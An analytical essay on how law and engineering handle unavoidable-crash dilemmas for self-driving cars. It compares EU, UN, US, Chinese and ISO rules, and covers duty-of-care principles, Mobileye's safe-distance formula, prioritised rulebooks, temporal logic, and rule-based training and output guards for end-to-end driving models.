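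The UN rules will probably not fill the gap. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting a new global regulation, but may give notice that it cannot do so. Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" turn the rules into American regulations, although it voted for them.

One reason is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither. American manufacturers also certify their own vehicles. NHTSA intervenes mainly when it finds a defect or a breach of a standard, so it might be slow to notice the hidden bias towards occupants that Goodall warned about.

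In Congress, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. According to Sidley, it would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. Neither change would settle how a car should choose between people. But a stronger federal role would make it more important for NHTSA to have a position on this, because fewer states could adopt their own.

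### China and the ISO standard

China has a binding technical standard and advisory ethics guidelines. Its science ministry published the guidelines, which cover research and development in driving automation, in July 2025. A national ethics committee drafted them, and they put human life and safety first.

China published GB 44721:2026, its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told the UN working group in January that the national rules were based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

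If the driver of a Level 3 car fails to take over when asked, the car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, changing lanes if necessary, to reach a safe state. This requirement is useful when the car has time to stop safely, but in a crash dilemma it doesn't have that time.

ISO 39003:2023, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, gives manufacturers guidance on ethical considerations in the safety of autonomous vehicles. It concerns Level 5 vehicles, which can drive anywhere without a human. It covers what a company should consider when designing the car's decision process but leaves the outcome to the company, so two manufacturers could both follow it and build cars that would hit different people in the same situation.

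That has some value, because a company that has considered the question and kept a record can at least explain its choice to a court or regulator. But it is a weak form of the legal route, because the manufacturer still chooses the moral rule.

Of these instruments, only the EU regulation limits whom a car may favour in an unavoidable crash, and none has a rule on the number of people at risk. The UN entries refer to the benchmark and the two collision clauses.

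| | Overall safety test | Duty in an unavoidable crash | Personal characteristics | Occupants and people outside | One person or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No more overall risk than comparable human driving | Minimise risks to everyone | Must not count | Occupants may not come first | No rule |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | At least as safe as a competent human driver | Aim to reduce severity | No rule | No rule | No rule |
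| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| US federal law and guidance | No unreasonable risk | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| ISO 39003:2023 | None | Manufacturer decides | Manufacturer decides | Manufacturer decides | Manufacturer decides |

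## Can a driver's ordinary duty of care settle the dilemma?

A country without a statute on crash dilemmas may still have law that resolves them, because drivers already owe each other a duty of care. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) take this view of the United States in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. They think engineers only need to translate existing law into requirements for the car, with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate".

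The project began at Ford, which has a policy of always following the law. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, wrote the article with colleagues at Ford. He explains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that they wanted to know whether the policy applied to automated cars and when such a car could ethically break a traffic law.

### Driving as a social contract

American states adapt their traffic codes from a model text, the Uniform Vehicle Code. It requires drivers to stay in their lane as far as practicable, follow at a reasonable distance and drive at a reasonable speed. They must also take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, whatever the other rules allow. California judges also tell juries that drivers must keep a lookout and control their speed and movement. Under a 1959 decision, ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking.

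D'Amato and colleagues call these rules a social contract for driving. Legislators and judges have refined them over time, so the team believes the rules already reflect the balance of safety and mobility society wants. Neither the codes nor the appeal decisions require a driver to work out which crash would be best for society, and the team concludes that an autonomous car has no such obligation either.

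The argument is weakest where it moves from law to ethics. The team relies on a version of social contract theory in which the duties defined by law are the only ethical requirements. But philosophers such as Rawls have often used an imagined contract to judge laws rather than to endorse whichever laws are in force. Traffic law also developed for human drivers, who cannot compare outcomes in half a second. It may lack a duty to minimise harm because humans could not fulfil one, rather than because anyone decided against it.

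The proposal has a clear political advantage. It would require automated cars to obey explicit traffic rules strictly, including speed limits that many people ignore, so a legislature that lowered a limit would actually slow these cars down. A developer who thinks a rule is pointless should raise that with regulators instead of choosing which laws to follow.

### When may a car break a traffic rule?

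A rule of strict obedience to traffic law needs an exception for emergencies, so that a vehicle can, for example, cross a double yellow line to avoid a pedestrian. The team bases this exception on the defence of necessity, which here has to justify only a traffic violation, not a killing.

Their model is the instruction that Florida judges read to juries. The Supreme Court of Florida authorised an amended version in *In Re: Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases* (2012), without ruling on whether it states the law correctly. The instruction sets six conditions: (1) the defendant reasonably believed there was an emergency, which they had not intentionally caused; (2) the emergency threatened significant harm to someone; (3) the harm was imminent; (4) the defendant had no reasonable way to avoid it except by breaking the law; (5) the defendant broke the law to avoid that harm; and (6)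 the harm avoided outweighed the harm done.

A car that briefly crosses the line on an empty road meets the last condition, since it harms nobody. If it swerves into a space hidden from its sensors, the harm it may do is unknown, and D'Amato and colleagues warn that a court could call this negligent. They would also let a car break the rule when the car itself caused the emergency. They are surely right that avoiding the person should come first, even if the car's maker then loses the defence in court.

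The team quotes *People v. Morris* (1987), in which the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of California wrote that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Yet the court rejected Ronald Morris's necessity defence and upheld his conviction for reckless driving. Morris said he had been hurrying because he believed his girlfriend was having a miscarriage. According to the court's footnotes, he rode a motorcycle through Ventura at more than 70 mph, ran a red light and used the bicycle lane to overtake cars. He didn't mention an emergency when the officer caught up with him in a driveway.

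The judges held that Morris could have telephoned for help. The quoted sentence is an aside about drivers who are injured or have an injured passenger. The ruling does support one of the team's limits, that a car may break a rule only if it has no lawful alternative.

*Leming v. Texas* (2016) supports the exception more directly. The team quotes a passage in which a driver commits no offence by leaving the lane somewhat to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. These examples were hypothetical, since the case concerned a drunk driver's challenge to a traffic stop, according to Justia's summary. The judges also split four to four on how to read the lane rule, as the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals explained in *The State of Texas v. Sheila Jo Hardin* (2022).

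*Hardin* was decided a few months after the team's article came out and gives them stronger legal support. A tyre of Hardin's rented truck had drifted over a lane line with no other vehicles nearby, and a majority held that leaving a lane is an offence only if it is unsafe. The ruling is about marked lanes, not double yellow lines specifically. The Texas code also lets drivers use a paved shoulder when necessary to avoid a collision. The State Prosecuting Attorney has asked in a petition whether an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road at night is enough to make using the shoulder necessary.

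The exception for emergencies has reasonable legal support, though the cases are less direct than they first appear. Engineers will still have to fill gaps, because the rules differ between states and few traffic violations reach an appeal court. Judges can also be very literal, as when a Florida court held that stopping more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a police stop.

### The principles in order

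D'Amato and colleagues turn this law into a short set of principles. The highest comes first:

- Principle 0: The car maintains a strict duty of care to each road user. It may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- Principle 1: The car may break a traffic rule if a collision is imminent, it cannot avoid the collision lawfully, it predicts that obeying would do greater harm, and it breaches no duty to anyone else.
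- Principle 2A: Otherwise, the car obeys explicit traffic rules.
- Principle 2B: Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may choose what keeps traffic moving, if the risk is reasonable. For example, it may treat a double-parked van as an obstruction and cross into the opposite lane to pass it.

The second sentence of Principle 0 resolves crash dilemmas. The team supports it by citing Thomson's 1985 article on the trolley problem, which borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights trump utility. But Thomson used that idea to explain why nobody may push a man off a bridge. In the same article she accepted that a bystander may turn the trolley towards one person, and that case looks more like steering a car.

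### Three envelopes around the car

To put the principles into a motion planner, the team draws three regions around the car, one inside another. They call them envelopes.

The ride comfort envelope is the largest. As long as other road users stay outside it, the car can respond to whatever they do without braking or steering uncomfortably. Manufacturers may size it to suit their brand's driving style.

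The duty of care envelope marks the minimum acceptable distance to another person, vehicle or object. It can vary with speed, weather, road surface and whether the other road user is in a vehicle or unprotected. It also depends on what the car can physically do and how others can reasonably be expected to behave.

The collision envelope is the outline of the car plus a small buffer for sensor error. If the planner predicts that someone will enter it, a collision is imminent, and Principle 1 allows the car to break a traffic rule only in that case. The team uses "imminent hazard" for whoever or whatever is involved in an actual or predicted breach of the envelope.

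In ordinary driving, the planner respects the two larger envelopes and obeys the traffic code. If it cannot do all of this, it gives up comfort. If someone comes too close but no collision is likely, it accepts the smaller gap, restores the distance within a reasonable time and keeps obeying the code. If it predicts a collision, it works down the following table and stops at the first row that an available path satisfies.

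| | The collision | Distance to the imminent hazard | Distance to everyone else | Traffic code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Avoid | Keep | Keep | Obey |
| If that is impossible | Avoid | Give up | Keep | Obey |
| If that is impossible | Avoid | Give up | Keep | May break, but must be able to return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the path |
| Last resort | Reduce, with all available braking and steering | Give up | Keep | Not specified |

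The condition about the end of the path is needed because a planner calculates only about 10 seconds ahead. Without it, the planner might choose a path that avoids the pedestrian but leaves the car facing a lorry just after the calculation ends.

The team adds a rule for sensor failures. If the planner was predicting a collision when it lost track of its surroundings, it must act as if the person is still there. A rule like this might have kept the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco from dragging the woman it had hit, if the software had detected that it had lost track of her.

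### The pedestrian and the double yellow line

D'Amato and colleagues demonstrate the method with a case in which a pedestrian suddenly steps out in front of a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. Braking alone will not prevent a collision.

If the oncoming lane is empty, the planner finds no available path in the first two rows of the table and moves on to the third. The car crosses the double yellow line, passes the pedestrian and returns to its lane. Crossing the line breaks the traffic code but breaches no duty to anyone.

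If a car is approaching in the oncoming lane, crossing the line would bring that car inside the duty of care envelope, so the planner must use the last row. To avoid involving the other driver, it stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can, and steers to soften the impact if possible, though it may still hit the pedestrian.

The same reasoning applies to the car on the city street with a cyclist in the next lane. It brakes and hits the pedestrian. The team's rule has two advantages over harm minimisation here. With a cost function, a revised estimate of the chance of hitting the cyclist could reverse the choice, whereas under the rule the choice stays the same as long as the swerve would bring the car too close to the cyclist. The rule also never compares the vulnerability of two cyclists, so it does not favour hitting the one with the helmet.

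In the worked crash, the car also brakes, and the pedestrian bears the harm. The car may not swerve and endanger the oncoming driver. Whether it may steer into the wall is less clear, because the team sometimes limits the duty of care to road users and sometimes extends it to objects. But they also write that a car facing one collision will not intentionally create another, which most naturally rules out the wall. The car would therefore take the same path as under occupant priority, though for a different reason.

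The number of people at risk makes no difference. If five people step out and one person is driving towards the car in the other lane, the car still brakes in its own lane and may hit all five. Coca-Vila reached similar results but had trouble defining a car's natural course. The team defines it as the driving corridor, the lane or sequence of lanes in which the car is due to travel. On a bend, this means following the road.

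### Is the strict duty already law?

American negligence law requires reasonable care. If a driver swerves round a child and clips another car, a jury decides whether that was reasonable, and the sudden-emergency doctrine gives the driver some leeway. The decision that California's jury instructions cite on swerving also depends on what is reasonable. None of this absolutely bans endangering one person to save another. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation is strict. They can defend it on moral grounds, but choosing it is then a moral decision that the law does not settle.

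They also depart from the law in how they treat severity. They count any collision as harm, however slight, so the planner never has to compare injuries, whereas Florida's instruction requires a comparison. If a pedestrian steps out and the car can save them only by scraping a van travelling in the next lane, a Florida jury would very probably accept the dented van as the lesser harm. Under the team's rule, the car must brake and hit the pedestrian. Passing the van too closely would break the rule even if the car didn't touch it. Read literally, the rule would also stop the car from steering into an empty parked car to save a child.

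Gerdes replies in the Stanford HAI interview that a collision involves too many unknowns for a car to calculate the outcome instantly. He also asks why a car should harm someone who was obeying the law and had nothing to do with the conflict. The team adds that its rule limits a crash to the people already involved, but admits that it does not guarantee the best outcome.

These replies are good arguments against swerving into a head-on collision, but not against scraping a van. A planner can't predict exactly who will be injured, but it can distinguish a light sideways contact from a frontal impact at 60 mph. The rule could allow contact with property or another vehicle when serious injury is very unlikely. Someone would then have to define "very unlikely", which brings back some of the weighing that the team wanted to avoid. That seems a minor drawback compared with hitting a pedestrian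 to avoid scratching a van.

Gerdes also expects a manufacturer to face significant liability if it designs a car to take one life to save five. That is plausible, but the pedestrian's family could also sue over a car that brakes.

### Who sets the distances?

The developer still chooses the size of the duty of care envelope, and that choice can determine who gets hit. Suppose the car can avoid the pedestrian by crossing the line, passing the oncoming car with 0.8 metres to spare. If the required distance is 0.6 metres, the car swerves and probably nobody is hurt. If it is 1.0 metre, the car brakes and hits the pedestrian. A company that wanted to look cautious might choose the larger figure without noticing this effect.

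D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly conservative envelope can rule out evasive manoeuvres that would have worked. This is partly why they don't simply adopt the longer following distances of responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. But a short distance is dangerous too, for instance when the car swerves past a cyclist who then wobbles.

The team wants courts to judge these programming decisions by the same standard of reasonableness as human driving, but courts would do so only after a crash. A legislature could act earlier, because a distance in metres is easier to understand than a weight in a cost function. Many American states already require drivers to leave at least three feet when they pass a cyclist.

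### People who cannot follow the rules

Gerdes's main moral argument is that when someone creates a conflict, the car should resolve it with that person. He told Stanford HAI that if people follow the rules, "they have nothing to fear from automated vehicles". This may reassure a careful adult, but a four-year-old or a person with dementia can't be expected to follow the rules. If they run into the road, the car puts the safety of the oncoming driver, who has a crumple zone and an airbag, ahead of theirs.

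The rule doesn't depend on who is at fault. An imminent hazard can arise because the car has failed. Suppose its brakes stop working while several people are lawfully using a crossing, and the car can miss them only by swerving towards someone else. The people on the crossing count as the imminent hazard, so the car may not swerve. They have done nothing wrong, and Gerdes's argument gives no reason why they should bear the harm.

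The best defence is that a duty of care begins well before the emergency. The team quotes only part of the Uniform Vehicle Code's sentence on due care. The rest requires drivers to take proper precaution on seeing a child or an obviously confused person. A developer could therefore enlarge the envelope around such people and have the car slow down sooner.

Koopman (2024) similarly argues, in slides on automated vehicle safety, that developers should avoid increasing the risk to any group, such as children, disabled pedestrians or cyclists, and make an extra effort to reduce it for vulnerable people. He also holds that good safety statistics are no defence if the car drove in a way that would have been negligent for a human. He thinks the robotaxi in the Cruise accident arguably should have been more cautious even before the impact, because it accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

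How much the duty of care helps depends on what the planner treats as reasonable behaviour by others. If the developer thinks a careful driver should expect a child to run out from a school queue, as the girl in Santa Monica did, the Waymo car may have been going too fast. If not, its driving may have met the duty of care even though it hit her. An engineer has to decide when the planner should allow for a child running out, because the legal standard is only "reasonable" behaviour.

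### Where does the passenger stand?

D'Amato and colleagues write mainly about the duty owed to other road users and do not clearly include the car's own passengers. Under ordinary law, a driver owes a duty of care to passengers as well. DriveSmartBC's *Swerving to Avoid a Deer* describes a Canadian case in which two passengers sued their driver, who had swerved because of a deer. The court found that the deer did not excuse his failure to drive with the required care.

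The envelopes cannot easily express this duty, because they measure the distance from the car to people outside it. Passengers are protected only indirectly, by the requirement that the car end in a safe state. In the German ethics commission's example of a hillside road with children ahead, this requirement presumably stops the car from going over the cliff, so the car would brake and might hit the children.

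The envelopes can also favour a passenger over a pedestrian. In Goodall's crosswalk case, a car is waiting when a distracted driver approaches from behind. If the next lane is clear, the car can avoid the collision by pulling into it. This move obeys the code and keeps the car at a distance from everyone, so it satisfies the first row of the table. But the driver behind may then hit the pedestrian. The planner would still allow the move, because it checks only whether its own car comes too close to anyone. The team does not discuss such a case. A jury might well find that a reasonable driver would have stayed put.

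### Later work and adoption

Gerdes once put less trust in the law, or at least in a narrow version of it. In an article by Carrier Management (2015), Patrick Lin credited him with "pointing out that we have to do more than just obey the law". The law he relied on in 2022 included court decisions and the defence of necessity as well as the traffic code, so his view changed less than it seems.

Gerdes has since extended the idea from emergencies to safety in general. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* (2023), he argues that society has already answered the question "How safe is safe enough?" through the duties it places on human drivers, who must act reasonably, keep a lookout and control their speed and motion. Britain's Law Commissions, by contrast, treated the question as a political one for ministers. Gerdes's approach also leaves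 developers some freedom, so two companies could still set different distances, and their cars could hit different people.

Ford is the only company known to have worked with the principles. Gerdes said in January 2023 that he and his colleagues were using them at Ford to develop requirements for automated vehicles. But in October 2022 Ford had already ended its support for Argo AI, the company developing its driverless system. No manufacturer or robotaxi operator appears to have announced that its cars follow the principles. In the Stanford HAI interview, Gerdes said that the industry did not fully accept that automated cars should always obey the law, since some developers want them to speed when human drivers do.

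Recent research on motion planning has mostly taken a different approach. Tolksdorf and colleagues describe current strategies as centred on minimising risk, which requires the kind of calculation that Gerdes rejects. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of how planners prepare for emergencies, discusses ranking the preservation of life above traffic rules, but treats this as an advanced module to add to existing planners.

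## How does a legal rule become something a car can follow?

Traffic codes in most American states forbid driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent" for the conditions. A human driver can obey this without putting a figure on it, but a motion planner compares numbers. An engineer therefore has to decide what speed is reasonable beside a row of parked vans in the rain, and every car with that software then drives at that speed. Similarly, somebody has to choose a size in metres for each of the three envelopes that D'Amato and colleagues draw around a car.

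An engineer can make a car break the law by setting its maximum speed too low as well as too high. Google once capped its test cars at 25 mph for safety, and Californian police stopped one for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, traces the stop to a Californian rule against driving slowly enough to block normal traffic, unless safety requires the low speed.

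### Why traffic law resists translation

Prakken, a specialist in artificial intelligence and law, examined how a computer could apply Dutch traffic law. Most of it is easier for a computer to apply than tax or social security law. There are few rules, they seldom change, and they are fairly concrete, because strangers have to coordinate at speed. The difficulties are exceptions, open-ended terms and conflicts between rules.

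Dutch drivers must keep to the right as much as possible. But a separate article lifts this duty in a motorway traffic jam, and drivers must also obey a police officer who waves them to the left. An engineer therefore can't tell from any single article whether a car in the left lane is breaking the law. Prakken suggests that software could rewrite the traffic code so that each rule lists its own exceptions. The first rule would then require drivers to keep right unless there is a traffic jam on a motorway or an officer directs otherwise.

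This works for exceptions that somebody has already written down. But Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids causing danger or obstructing traffic, and it overrides any specific rule that would be dangerous to follow. Nobody can list all those situations in advance. Researchers have done better with small areas of law. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a project that put Queensland's overtaking rules into formal logic and had experts interpret simulated overtaking.

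Some conflicts between traffic rules have an official answer. A driver may not block a junction, but must stop there if a police officer orders it, because Dutch law puts officers' instructions first. The written law did not settle whether a driver who is changing lanes or reversing must give way even to traffic that would normally have to wait. An engineer working from the text alone would have had to guess until 2002, when the Dutch Supreme Court decided that the driver must give way.

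Even the concrete rules contain open-ended terms. A yellow light means stop, unless the car is so close that it cannot reasonably do so. Prakken points out that an engineer doesn't need a full definition of "reasonably", only a policy that complies with the rule. For example, a car might stop at yellow whenever it can do so by braking at 3 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough to count as reasonable on almost any reading. Prakken would like government and industry, perhaps with insurers, to write such policies as common standards.

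The method works only when there is a safe side to err on. A crash dilemma has none, because extra caution towards a pedestrian, for example, means more danger for a cyclist. Prakken proposes working first on avoiding dilemmas, which hardly ever appear in Dutch case law. The closest case Prakken found concerned a driver who swerved for a roe deer at night and hit another car. The Supreme Court held that nobody could expect the driver to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself.

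### A formula for keeping your distance

Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, is the best-known attempt to express the duty of care in mathematics. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) builds it from five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way. They should take care where the view is limited, and they must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

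The rule against hitting the car in front becomes a minimum following distance. The formula assumes the worst case the rear car must allow for, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up, and the rear car then brakes only gently.

*safe distance = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B*

Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *w* is the front car's speed, *t* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is its gentlest braking afterwards, and *B* is the front car's hardest braking. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), *t* is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8 metres per second squared.

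| | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during the response time | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Extra travel because it speeds up | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.3 |
| Its braking distance from 21 metres per second | 21² ÷ 8 | 55.1 |
| Less the front car's braking distance | 20² ÷ 16 | −25.0 |
| Safe distance | | 40.4 |

The two speeds are measurements and a computer's response time is largely a technical fact, but the braking figures are value judgements. If the engineer assumes that the front car might brake at 10 rather than 8, the safe distance grows to 45.4 metres. If it might stop instantly, for instance by hitting something, the distance is 65.4 metres. A lane of cars 4.5 metres long carries about 1,600 an hour at the original spacing, but only about 1,030 at 65.4 metres. If the front car is still assumed to brake at 8 but the rear car is set to brake at 6 instead of 4, the safe distance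 falls to 22 metres, but the rear car's passengers and anyone behind must put up with harder stops.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows these rules never hits the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car responds in time to stop, and it does not set off again until the distance is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with a computer-checked proof for travel along the lane. But the proof holds only within the assumed figures, so choosing *B* means deciding which sudden stops could still cause a crash.

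Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the figures. Germany's decree already sets one by letting a car assume that other vehicles brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly notes that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what each society accepts.

The formula helps little in a crash dilemma, because the distance is already too short. The car must then follow the rule about avoiding an accident without causing another, which lets it swerve only if it still responds safely to everybody else on the road. In the worked crash, it therefore must not enter the oncoming lane. It brakes and may hit the pedestrian, as it would under the principles of D'Amato and colleagues.

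The model then assigns responsibility. The car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out against a red light when the car is already too close. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must allow for them. How the engineer classifies the street can therefore determine who is blamed. The model guarantees that the car will not cause a collision, but not that as few people as possible will get hurt.

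### Rules in order of priority

A car has to follow dozens of rules at once, and in an emergency it cannot satisfy them all. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. Each rule gives every possible path a violation score, which is zero if the path complies and higher for more serious breaches. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harm might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

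A rulebook is a set of such rules ranked by priority. The planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. For example, it could compare two paths from the worked crash, using each person's risk of death as the harm score.

| Rule, highest first | Brake in lane | Steer into the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm people outside the car | 0.50 | 0 |
| Do not harm people inside the car | 0 | 0.40 |
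| Stay in the lane | 0 | 1 |

The paths score differently on the top rule, so the planner does not use the other two scores, and the car steers into the wall. If the rule about people inside the car came first, the car would brake and hit the pedestrian.

Censi and colleagues also allow rulebooks in which some rules are not ranked against each other. Suppose both rules about harm rank above staying in the lane, but neither ranks above the other. One path is better than another only if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher rule. Braking does worse for people outside the car, steering into the wall does worse for people inside, and no higher rule can make up for either. Neither path therefore counts as better. The lane rule cannot decide between them, because doing better on a lower rule never makes up for doing worse on a higher one.

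The car must still act, so the developers have to complete the ranking. They can put one rule above the other, or give both the same rank and combine them into a single score. If they add the two risks with equal weight, braking scores 0.50 and steering into the wall scores 0.40, so the car steers into the wall. The combined score is the same harm-weighted cost function, applied at only one level of the rulebook.

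German law may allow only the second option, just as it may allow only the neutral setting on the ethical knob. A legislature that wanted a definite answer would then have to rank the two rules about harm equally and say how to combine them.

Strict ranking can also be harsh. If braking carried only a 0.001 risk for the pedestrian, a car programmed to protect people outside it first would still drive into the wall and expose its passenger to a risk of 0.40. Few people would want that, whichever group they think should have priority.

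An experiment by the nuTonomy team shows how much the order of the rules matters. In a simulation, a car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The team limited the car's braking so that it could not stop in time. When the planner treated all collisions equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the planner treated collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. A literal reading of the UN clause "shall not cause a collision" would have the same effect.

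Censi and colleagues prove that developers can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the very bottom of a rulebook without reversing any existing preference. A parliament could therefore set the top-priority rules and leave the rest to companies. Section 1e of the German act already resembles the top of a rulebook, since it puts human life above property and animals.

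NuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. The team estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Although the company was selling the engineering, the team concluded that engineers should not choose the rules and priorities for safety and liability, and that regulations should set them after an informed public debate.

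### Traffic rules that a machine can check

Many traffic rules concern the order and timing of events. A driver who passes a broken-down car must return to the lane afterwards, and a driver at a stop sign must stop before entering the junction. Temporal logic is a formal language with terms for "always", "eventually" and "until", so engineers can write these rules without ambiguity and a program can check a planned path against them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, lists formal versions of the rules for interstates and intersections.

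Signal temporal logic, a common version of temporal logic, also measures how well a path complies. Under the rule "always stay at least 40.4 metres behind the car in front", a path whose smallest gap is 43.4 metres scores +3, and one whose smallest gap is 37.4 metres scores −3. A rulebook can use these scores directly.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) combines the logic with a strict ranking of the rules. In its example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the car has to break the rule about staying in it. The planner ranks a path that hits the vehicle last. It also rejects the path that makes the most progress, because that path never returns to the lane. It chooses the path that passes the vehicle and then moves back into the lane.

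Comparing many ranked rules normally takes a lot of computing, so Halder and colleagues round each score and combine the scores into one number, with the most important rule's digits first. If the scores in the rulebook above become single digits, braking in lane is 500 and steering into the wall is 041, so the car steers into the wall because that number is lower. Strict ranking would also make the car sacrifice its passenger to remove a tiny risk to the pedestrian. Rounding can prevent this, because a risk of 0.001 becomes zero, which makes braking 000. But whoever chooses the rounding decides how much risk to a pedestrian the car ignores.

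Formal methods can also constrain less predictable software. *SanDRA* (2025) lets a large language model make driving decisions and keeps them safe using reachability analysis, which calculates where vehicles could get to within a given time. *MakSafe* (2026) presents a framework for writing safety rules about space and time and checking whether vehicles follow them.

A machine check can establish that a path satisfies a formula, but not that the formula captures the law or that the sensors have detected everyone on the road. In a crash dilemma, every path violates some rule, so the check rejects them all. The car then needs a way to rank the paths, which the logic does not provide.

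### When no line of code contains the rule

Many developers are moving from planners that an engineer could program with rules to end-to-end driving models. These are neural networks that turn camera images and other sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. Developers train them on recorded driving because they cannot write rules for every odd situation. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports that models trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to roadworks, emergency vehicles and unusual pedestrians, although nobody programmed those responses.

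The drawback is that an engineer cannot find the speed limit by inspecting such a model. According to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a benchmark for obedience to traffic signs, these models are not explicitly trained on traffic regulations, so developers mostly hope that the examples convey the rules or filter the results afterwards. Prakken argued that even a trained car needs a formal version of the law, because engineers must have something to compare its behaviour with. Developers can also use the formal rules in training.

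### Rules as a training signal

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a small driving model on parts of the British Highway Code. The model first learned to copy an automated expert driver in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It then tried four slightly different actions for each scene. A program projected where each action would take the car and gave the action +1 for every applicable rule it kept and −1 for every one it broke. Training favoured the higher-scoring actions but penalised the model for straying far from the expert.

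The rules covered speed, following distance and giving way. The table shows results for the best of three training methods, tested on about 3,600 images not used in training.

| | After copying the expert | After training on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| All rule checks passed | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Slowing when it had to give way | 0% | 100% |
| Following distance (−1 is worst, +1 is best) | 0.75 | 0.80 |

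A model trained to copy an expert driver did not learn to slow down for people with priority, and it learned to drive too fast on ice because the demonstrations sometimes broke the rules. Rule training corrected both faults but helped much less with following distance, which depends on what other vehicles do from moment to moment. In these tests, the model only predicted its next few actions from recorded images and never drove a whole route.

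The program averages the scores for the applicable rules without ranking them, which is a weakness in a crash dilemma. If all three rules apply and the car breaks one, its rule score is the same whichever one it breaks, so failing to slow for a child is penalised no more than following a lorry too closely. The team could add priorities to the reward, but training would still only make the preferred behaviour more likely.

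The translation also lost some of the law's moral content. The Highway Code gives the most responsibility to road users who can do the most harm, a principle that might well affect whom a car should endanger. Dagda and colleagues encoded only duties to give way at junctions and crossings. That is a sensible start for an experiment, but it is not enough for a company to claim that its car follows the principle.

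### A check on the output

A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and check each command before it reaches the brakes and steering. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built a guard that does this using five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and stability in bends. Each rule sets a limit on acceleration or steering, and the guard replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one within all the limits.

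Most of the limits come from a simple calculation. The highest speed from which a car can stop within a distance *d* is the square root of 2 × *b* × *d*, where *b* is its braking rate. In the example of the pedestrian on the city street, that speed is 25 mph. The car is traveling at 30 mph, so the guard brakes. Engineers can trace each intervention to the rule that caused it.

The team tested the guard in CARLA on a leading end-to-end model, using short routes with rare hazards.

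| Share of routes with | Model alone | Model with guard |
|---|---|---|
| A collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| A collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| A collision with fixed surroundings | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Driving that was too slow | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians but made the car slower. The delay may be a legal problem as well as an inconvenience, since Californian police once stopped a Google car for driving too slowly.

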